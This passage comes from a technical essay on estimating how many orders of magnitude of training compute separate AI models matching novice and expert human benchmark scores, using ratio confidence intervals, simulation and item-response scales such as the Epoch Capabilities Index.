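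Based on simulations, *Ratios* (Franz, 2007) recommends the delta method only when the standard error of the denominator is less than a third of the denominator. For a compute width, the denominator is the slope. The next table applies both methods to lines fitted to different selections of models from Epoch AI's GPQA table, keeping the human errors at 5 and 3 points.

| Models on the line | Slope | Width | Delta method, 95% | Fieller, 95% |
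|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative figures | 12 ± 3 | 2.6 | 1.0 to 4.2 | 1.4 to 5.4 |
| All 20 | 10.8 ± 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.9 to 4.8 | 1.5 to 7.2 |
| 12 with at least 10^24 FLOP, without DeepSeek's | 9.1 ± 3.4 | 3.4 | 0.6 to 6.2 | 1.7 to 13 |
| 14 with at least 10^24 FLOP | 3.9 ± 3.3 | 8.0 | −5.6 to 21.6 | 2.7 or more, with no upper limit |

In the last row, the slope's error is nearly as large as the slope. The delta method still gives a finite interval, but about a fifth of it lies below zero, which makes no sense for a width. Fieller's method also allows widths below −11.7, which would mean that scores fall as compute rises. If we exclude those, we can conclude from the 14 models only that the width is at least 2.7 OOMs.

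Franz cites proofs that any method which always gives finite limits can miss the true ratio far more often than it claims to, so an interval without an upper limit does not by itself mean the method has failed. He also warns against reporting a ratio only when its interval is finite, because the reported intervals can then contain the true ratio much less than 95% of the time. A measurer who drops the benchmarks with flat curves without saying so would make this mistake. Health economists have the same problem when they estimate the cost of an extra year of life for a treatment that barely extends life. *Regression methods for cost-effectiveness analysis with different censoring times or terminating events* recommends looking at the costs and the benefits together instead of relying on the ratio's interval alone. The equivalent here is to publish the gap in points and the slope, each with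 its error, beside the width.

### Errors that cancel

An error that shifts the whole curve moves the novice and expert crossing points equally, so it doesn't change the gap between them on a log-compute scale. For example, a shared assumption about chips might halve every compute estimate.

| Error | Effect on one crossing point | Effect on the width |
|---|---|---|
| Every compute estimate is off by the same factor | Shifts by that factor | None |
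| Every model score is off by the same number of points, e | Shifts by e / b | None |
| Both human scores are off by e points in the same direction | Shifts by e / b | None |
| One human score is off by e points | Shifts by e / b if it is that score's crossing | Changes by e / b |
| The slope is off by 10% | Grows with distance from the middle of the data | Changes by about 10% |
| Compute estimates get worse as models get larger | Largest at the upper end | Stretches or shrinks |

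The last row is a real possibility, since developers reveal the least about their largest models. Suppose the estimates are right at 10^24 FLOP, but an estimate of 10^26 is only half the true value. A true range of 2.3 OOMs would then be estimated as 2.0, and a measured width of 2.6 OOMs would correspond to a true width of about 3.0.

The slope matters more the further a crossing point lies from the data. A fitted line is most certain at the average of its points, and any error in the slope swings it around that centre. For a human score H that crosses at x on the log scale,

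variance of x ≈ (σ_H² + σ_h² + (x − x̄)² × σ_b²) / b²

Here x̄ is the average log compute of the models, and σ_h is the error in the line's height at that point. For the line through all 20 GPQA models, the centre is at about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and σ_h is 1.9 points. The novice score of 34% is almost at the centre, so the point where the line reaches it, 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, has an error of only 0.3 OOMs, or a factor of two. The line reaches the expert score 2.9 OOMs further right, at about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, with an error of 1.0 OOM, or a factor of ten. The estimate of 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP, from extending the line from Llama 3.1-405B at 12 points per OOM, is well within that error.

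Even an error of 1.0 OOM is too small for the expert crossing, because it is calculated as if the line stays straight up to 65% and leaves out uncertainty about the curve's shape. The S-shaped curves fitted to the Llama models put the expert crossing at 1.4 × 10^26 or 9 × 10^26 FLOP.

The formula also describes the average model of the period, and a particular developer's model could easily score 8.4 points above or below the line. Allowing for that raises the error on the novice crossing from 0.3 to about 0.8 OOMs. The larger error is consistent with the roughly 50-fold difference in training compute among five models that scored within two points of 34%.

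### When two baselines are both defensible

GPQA's experts scored 65%, or 74% with clear mistakes discounted. At 12 points per OOM, the difference is 0.75 OOMs, almost as large as the standard error of the whole width. Averaging the two scores to get 69.5 ± 4.5 would be wrong, because they come from the same answers by the same people, and the higher one estimates how specialists would do without clear mistakes rather than how they do on the test. Testing a thousand more experts would make both scores more precise without bringing them closer together.

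The clearest way to handle this is to calculate each case separately:

- With the raw score of 65%, the width is 2.6 ± 0.8 OOMs.
- With the adjusted score of 74%, it is 3.3 ± 1.0 OOMs.

A forecaster who needs one number can instead assign probabilities to the two definitions and report them. For example, with 70% on the raw score and 30% on the adjusted score, the average width is 2.8 OOMs. Its variance is the weighted average of the two variances, 0.74, plus 0.12 for the disagreement between the definitions. The error is the square root of that sum, 0.9 OOMs. If the two separate estimates appear beside the combined one, readers can redo the calculation with their own weights.

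The measurer also has to choose whether to set the expert mark on MMLU at 80%, 85% or 89.8%, and whether to take the slope on GPQA from the mixed set of models or from a single recipe. Resampling the data only gives an interval around whichever answer the measurer chose.

### A simulation from start to finish

Formulas handle one or two errors at a time. A simulation can combine all of them, including a curve that is not straight. A measurer would do the following for each definition of novice and expert:

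1. Resample the questions, with repeats allowed, and use the same draw for the people and for every model. Keep related questions together. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) does this with whole segments of conversation and applies each draw to every model setting, so that the comparisons stay paired.
2. Resample the people within each group, keeping all of a person's answers together, and recalculate the novice and expert scores. If the source gives only a total, as for MATH, draw the score from a beta distribution with parameters 1 + correct answers and 1 + wrong answers.
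3. Resample the models by family, since models with the same recipe tend to sit on the same side of the line.
4. Draw each model's training compute from its interval on a log scale. For GPT-4, Epoch AI's 90% interval corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.22 OOMs. Add one random factor that applies to every model, for shared bias.
5. Refit the curve and solve for both crossing points.
6. Record the width, or record that there is no crossing, which happens if the slope is zero or negative, the ceiling is below the expert score, or the novice score is below the guessing level.
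7. Repeat this 10,000 times. Report the median, the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles (the values that cut off the lowest and highest fortieth of the results), and the share of draws with no crossing.

*evalci* (2026), a free Python library, calculates clustered and paired errors for model scores, which helps to check the first step.

The fourth step flattens the slope further, because the published compute estimates already contain errors and drawing new values around them adds more. If error already makes up a fifth of the variance in the estimates, the slope falls from 12 to about 10 points per OOM in an average draw. Franz describes measurement-error models, which use the known size of the error to correct for this flattening.

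Draws with no crossing because of a flat slope or a low ceiling need to stay in the results as widths without an upper limit. With a slope of 3.9 ± 3.3, about 12% of draws would have a slope below zero. Deleting them would leave a finite 97.5% quantile, even though the data don't give the width an upper limit. With 12 ± 3, fewer than one draw in 10,000 has a slope below zero, so the quantiles are barely affected. Between these cases, when the slope's error is more than a third of the slope, Franz recommends a bootstrap that resamples Fieller's test statistic instead of the ratio.

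## Putting people and models on one scale across benchmarks

A width from one benchmark depends on a few human scores and on a curve that flattens at both ends. Pooling benchmarks adds human scores, and it reduces the flattening problem because easy tests separate weak models and hard tests separate strong ones. But 60% on an easy test is a weaker result than 60% on a hard one, so researchers who pool tests need a scale that accounts for difficulty.

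### Item response theory

Examiners have the same problem when people sit different versions of an exam. Their usual solution is item response theory, which Columbia University's *Item Response Theory* describes as a family of mathematical models that relate a hidden trait, such as ability, to the answers people give. In the simplest version, every person has an ability θ and every question has a difficulty d. The chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them, through an S-shaped logistic curve:

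P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − d)))

Someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance is 73% if their ability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% if it is two units above and 27% if it is one unit below. Many versions multiply the gap between ability and difficulty, θ − d, by a slope, which is high for questions that sharply separate weaker from stronger candidates.

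The same equation can link models that never took the same test. Suppose, for illustration, that three models have these scores and that every test has a slope of 1:

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 50% | not tested |
| B | not tested | 73% | 27% |
| C | not tested | not tested | 50% |

Let the difficulty of test 2 be 0. Model A then has an ability of 0 and model B an ability of 1. Model B scored 27% on test 3, so the difficulty of test 3 is 2, one unit above B's ability. Model C scored 50% on test 3, so its ability is also 2. C is therefore two units better than A and should score about 88% on test 2, which it never took.

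Model B is the only link between A and C. If B's developer had trained it specially for test 2, B would look too strong, which would make test 3 look too hard and C look stronger than it is. Real datasets reduce this risk because many models have taken more than one test.

The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving every slope. The analyst has to fix both by convention, and abilities from two separate fits may be in different units.

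### The Rosetta Stone paper and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and colleagues applied this idea to whole benchmarks, because results for individual questions are often unavailable. Their equation for the score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is the logistic curve, C_m is the model's ability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is its slope. The dataset has 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own runs and the rest from outside sources, including developers. The dataset excludes models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

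A program starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to make the squared differences between predicted and actual scores as small as possible. A small penalty on large values keeps the estimates from becoming extreme. To fix the zero and the unit, Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning about sentences, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60, Claude 3 Opus at 1.67 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

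The fit explains 86% of the variation in scores, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. A straight line cut off at 0 and 100% fits about as well, so the data don't show that the logistic curve is the better choice. When Ho and colleagues randomly dropped some benchmarks and refitted the scale 100 times, the yearly improvement stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95% of the fits.

The most informative check uses data from outside the scale. METR measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete, where length is the time people need to do the task. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between ability and the logarithm of this task length on about 60% of the models and tested it on the others. Ability explained 85% of the variation. Scores on GPQA Diamond alone explained 75%, and the median for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data was 62%. Combining benchmarks therefore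 adds information, at least about software tasks.

The scale is least reliable at the top. *A benchmark is a sensor* compares a test to an instrument that is sensitive only to abilities near the test's difficulty. When almost every model scores near zero on a new benchmark, the scores give little information about how hard it is, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of such tests. Human scores near the ceiling are also imprecise measures of ability. On a logistic curve, a one-point error at 96.8% moves the inferred ability about eight times as far as a one-point error at 50%.

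Epoch AI regularly updates its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and requires at least four benchmark scores for each model. The same ECI value corresponds to a different score on each test. For example, Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* gives a version of GPT-5 mini an ECI of about 142, with 78% on a mock AIME and 19% on FrontierMath.

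According to Epoch AI, a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a forum essay, argues that modelling assumptions set the intervals, as they do for IQ, where a step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in ability as a step from 85 to 100. The objection is sound, but it matters less for a gap measured in compute than for claims about how fast AI is improving. Converting the scale's units to compute requires only that ability rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, and Ho and colleagues found that it appears to.

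### Entering people as if they were models

The ECI had no human baseline at first, according to a reply under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added one by treating each group of people as another model in the database, with the group's published scores as its results. It also fitted a straight line to the abilities of the three best models at each date and found when that line reached each group's ability.

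| Group | Ability | Human scores listed for the group | Date the trend reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | MMLU 34.5%, ScienceQA 88.4%, TriviaQA 79.7% | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | GPQA Diamond 21.9%, GSM8K 96.8%, MATH 40%, OSWorld (computer tasks) 72.4% | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | GPQA Diamond 81.2% and 69.7%, MMLU 89.8% | May 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | FrontierMath 35%, PRBench Finance 79.6% | no date given |
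| Top performer | 4.53 | MATH 90%, GeoBench (locating photographs) 90% | October 2027 (forecast) |

The skilled generalist is just below Claude 3 Opus, and the domain expert is level with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Lab got this sensible-looking order only after removing eight of the 38 benchmarks, including ARC-AGI, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Most of the eight are common-sense or visual tests that people find easy and models found hard. With all 38 included, average humans ranked above both skilled generalists and domain experts, because they had taken the tests that models found hard, while the experts had taken graduate science exams.

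The Lab tested this explanation by filling in missing scores, assuming that generalists and experts would score 100% wherever average humans scored above 90%. Most of the expert groups then moved back above the average humans, though the average humans still ranked higher than they should. Missing data is therefore probably a large part of the problem. Removing the tests is defensible for a scale of technical skill, but the Lab chose the benchmarks partly to put the groups in a sensible order, so that order is not evidence that the method works.

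Each group has only two to four scores, and several of those scores are flawed. The 89.8% on MMLU is an estimate, the 21.9% on GPQA Diamond is below chance, and the PRBench figure is an agreement rate. The Lab's table labels both MATH scores as covering all levels but lists them under Level 5. TriviaQA is on the list of removed benchmarks, but its human score still appears among the technical baselines.

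The logistic curve also starts at 0%, although random guessing scores 25% on MMLU and GPQA. On such a curve with a slope of 1, GPQA's novice score of 34% and expert score of 65% are 1.3 units apart. On a curve that starts at 25%, they are 2.1 units apart, because 34% is only 12% of the way from guessing to a perfect score. Refitting would change the slopes too, but ignoring guessing probably makes novices look closer to experts than they are.

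### The forecast for top performers

The forecast of October 2027 has a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028, but this interval does not include the uncertainty in the top performers' ability. That uncertainty is large because the ability estimate is based on two scores, one from an olympiad medallist and one from a player of a geography game. The Lab's definition of top performers mentions Fields medallists, but the data contain no Fields medallist's score.

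On FrontierMath, one of the hardest benchmarks in the database, the committee's 35% is the pooled score of the eight teams at MIT. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), GPT-6 Astra has since scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems from Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest level. Although the teams never attempted Tier 4, it's hard to see how the committee could still be ahead of the best models in mathematics. This doesn't refute the forecast for top performers, because nobody in that group has a FrontierMath score.

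The wider index is closer to the Lab's trend. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives the model an ECI of 167, 17 points above GPT-5. The 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 correspond to 0.7 to 0.8 units on Ho and colleagues' scale. A rough conversion to the Lab's units puts Astra at about 3.6 or 3.7, and the Lab's trend predicts 3.6 for that month. The best model in September 2026 was therefore in line with the trend and almost a full unit below the top performers' mark. A model can saturate a FrontierMath tier and still be below that mark on the index because the index averages over many other skills.

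A reader of the Lab's post objected that models can't have passed average humans and experts in any ordinary sense, since those people still have jobs. Laura Domenech, a research fellow at the Lab, agreed that matching experts on benchmarks doesn't mean replacing them at work, but pointed out that real experts took these tests under time limits and did worse than the leading models. Both have a point, because the crossing dates describe closed questions with checkable answers, while real work also involves ambiguity, judgement and long projects, which the Lab says benchmarks deliberately leave out.

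### From ability units to orders of magnitude

The conversion uses the regression of ability on training compute F from which Ho and colleagues estimated algorithmic progress:

C = k × ln(F) + b

The constant k is the ability gained for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. One OOM is 2.303 of these units, because ln(10) = 2.303. If A_N and A_E are the abilities of the novice and expert groups, the width is

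width = (A_E − A_N) / (2.303 × k)

The intercept b cancels, as it does for a single benchmark. The table applies the formula to the Lab's human groups using several of Ho and colleagues' slopes.

| Models used for the slope | Ability per OOM | Skilled generalist to domain expert | Average human to domain expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.28 | 3.6 OOMs | 7.2 OOMs |
| Average of three LLaMA families | 0.39 | 2.6 OOMs | 5.1 OOMs |
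| LLaMA 2 | 0.46 | 2.2 OOMs | 4.3 OOMs |
| All models with compute estimates | 0.51 | 2.0 OOMs | 3.9 OOMs |

As on a single benchmark, the family slopes give effective compute and the slope for all models gives something closer to physical compute. The distance from domain expert to top performer is also 1.99 units, so its widths are the same as those in the last column, but the human data behind it are much weaker.

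These widths are probably too large, because the human groups and the slopes come from different fits. The Lab removed WinoGrande and fixed its scale with ScienceQA, which changed the size of the unit. GPT-5 leads Claude 3 Opus by 0.98 units on Ho and colleagues' scale and by almost 1.3 on the Lab's. The Lab's units therefore seem to be about three-quarters as large, which would reduce the gap between generalists and experts from 2.6 OOMs to about 2.0.

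The crossing dates provide a check on the width that doesn't depend on units. The trend took 15 months to go from skilled generalist to domain expert. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms become six times as efficient, effective compute grows thirtyfold a year, or 1.5 OOMs, which comes to 1.8 OOMs over 15 months. With algorithmic progress of threefold a year, the 15-month figure is 1.5 OOMs, and with twentyfold it is 2.5. This supports a width of about 2 effective OOMs, or a hundredfold, though the check isn't fully independent because the sixfold figure comes from Ho and colleagues' data.

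The fixed-recipe estimate for GPQA alone was about twice as wide, at 4.0 to 4.4 OOMs. Models took fourteen months to pass from the non-experts' 34% to the experts' 65% on GPQA, almost the same time as on the pooled scale, so the two methods differ on compute but not on dates. The logistic curve accounts for scores rising faster in the middle of the range, but the straight line for GPQA does not. The pooled scale, however, may place generalists too high, because it combines their GPQA score with 96.8% on school arithmetic and 72.4% on computer tasks.

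A proper estimate would fit the human groups, the models and the compute data together, then regress ability on compute within that fit. Neither Ho and colleagues nor the Lab has published one. It would still rely on extrapolation at the top of the scale, because the LLaMA families used to estimate the slope had no reasoning training and were almost certainly below the domain expert in ability.

### Four skills instead of one

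The Lab returned to the problem of tests that are easy for humans in late August 2026 with *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*. It estimates four abilities for every model and human group. Each benchmark has its own weight for each ability, and a strong ability can make up for a weak one. Each benchmark's curve starts at the score expected from guessing. Because the method is Bayesian, it produces a range of plausible values for each ability instead of one best value.

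The data fill only 6% of the grid of test-takers and benchmarks, and repeated runs at first gave different answers. The Lab therefore added two assumptions. The first is that experts must be at least as good as generalists on every skill, and committees at least as good as their members. The second is that new models in a series tend to improve on older ones, though the data can override this. With both assumptions, all ten runs found the same four skills and predicted held-out scores much better than a single index did. Because the analysis assumes that experts are at least as good as generalists, that ranking can't be evidence about where the groups belong.

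| Skill | Typical benchmarks | Position of the best models, six of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI-2, visual puzzles | About level with skilled generalists, forecast to reach domain experts in spring 2027 and top performers in mid-2028 |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, WMDP (hazardous biology and chemistry) | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | Reaching skilled generalists in summer 2026, forecast to pass expert committees by mid-2027 |
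| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Below people, but nobody has run these tests on recent models |

The other four runs fit the scores equally well but give different results. In those runs, models are still below average humans on fluid intelligence and will soon pass every human group on agentic tasks. The October 2027 forecast for top performers therefore splits into several dates, from one already past for science to mid-2028 for abstract puzzles.

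The science result is overstated. The post puts every model since 2023 above the human groups in science, but GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond that year, less than half of either expert score. The method probably credits much of the experts' success on GPQA to fluid intelligence, while their 43% on the chemistry part of WMDP lowers their estimated science ability. The Lab says the result reflects breadth of recall more than the ability to do science.

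Some human scores also changed groups between the two versions. The MMLU estimate of 89.8% went from domain expert to "high school top performer", the olympiad medallist went from top performer to domain expert, and the Lab dropped OpenAI's GPQA experts from its list. Only one of the three scores that had defined the domain expert at 2.54 remains in that group, now with a dozen others, mostly in biology and chemistry. The follow-up has no compute regression, so compute widths can't yet be calculated for its four skills.

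### Difficulty levels written for people

Both versions of the Lab's scale measure difficulty by how models perform, so a new batch of models can change every score. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou et al.) instead defines levels of difficulty in words. Its battery, ADeLe, has 18 scales, including logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and the amount of work a question takes. A language model rated each of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. For most kinds of knowledge, level 1 corresponds to elementary school, level 3 to high school and level 5 to graduate study or beyond.

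A model's ability on a scale is roughly the difficulty level at which it answers half the questions correctly, provided the questions are no harder on any other scale. *Tracking AI Progress Across 18 Cognitive Dimensions*, another post from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, traces progress over time using the scores of 21 models. By 2025 the best models had passed level 5 in every group of scales. But no question in the battery is rated above level 5, so ability estimates above that level are extrapolated from questions those models usually answer correctly.

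The post also added a human reference from 183 questions of TIMSS, an international test of schoolchildren. It represented a pupil at about the top 20% mark with an imaginary one who correctly answers every question that at least 20% of real 13-to-14-year-olds got right and fails all the others. Models surpassed this pupil between mid-2023 and mid-2024 on all seven groups of scales where the comparison was possible. The imaginary pupil is a crude stand-in because real pupils don't answer so consistently, and the post has no comparable reference for experts.

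Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, tried to anchor the levels to the whole world's population. If a share p of all people could answer a question, its level is

L = −log_B(p)

With a base B of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and one that one person in a thousand can answer is at level 3. Each scale has its own base, which Romero and colleagues estimated from tests with published human results, such as TIMSS and PISA. In base 10, a novice who can answer questions that half of all people can answer is 2.7 levels below an expert who can answer questions that one person in a thousand can. With this definition, the same distance would mean the same rarity of skill on every test.

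Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues used a language model to estimate how other populations would score. They gave the model each question, the question's success rate in a known group and a description of that group, and asked it to predict the rate for another population. They checked the method by predicting a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, and the errors were low for the best prompts. This check can't show that the method works for people who never appear in any sample. *Tracking AI Progress Across 18 Cognitive Dimensions*, a post written with access to some of the data, judged the extrapolation to the whole world too fragile to use.

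Expressing the gap between novices and experts in training compute on these scales would require the novice's level, the expert's level, and how much a model's level rises with each tenfold increase in training compute. Zhou et al. provide partial evidence on the last of these. They found that ability on the knowledge scales depends mostly on model size, with diminishing returns, while reasoning and social skills improve more in models that write out long chains of thought. This fits the GPQA results, where o1 improved on GPT-4o far more in physics than in biology.
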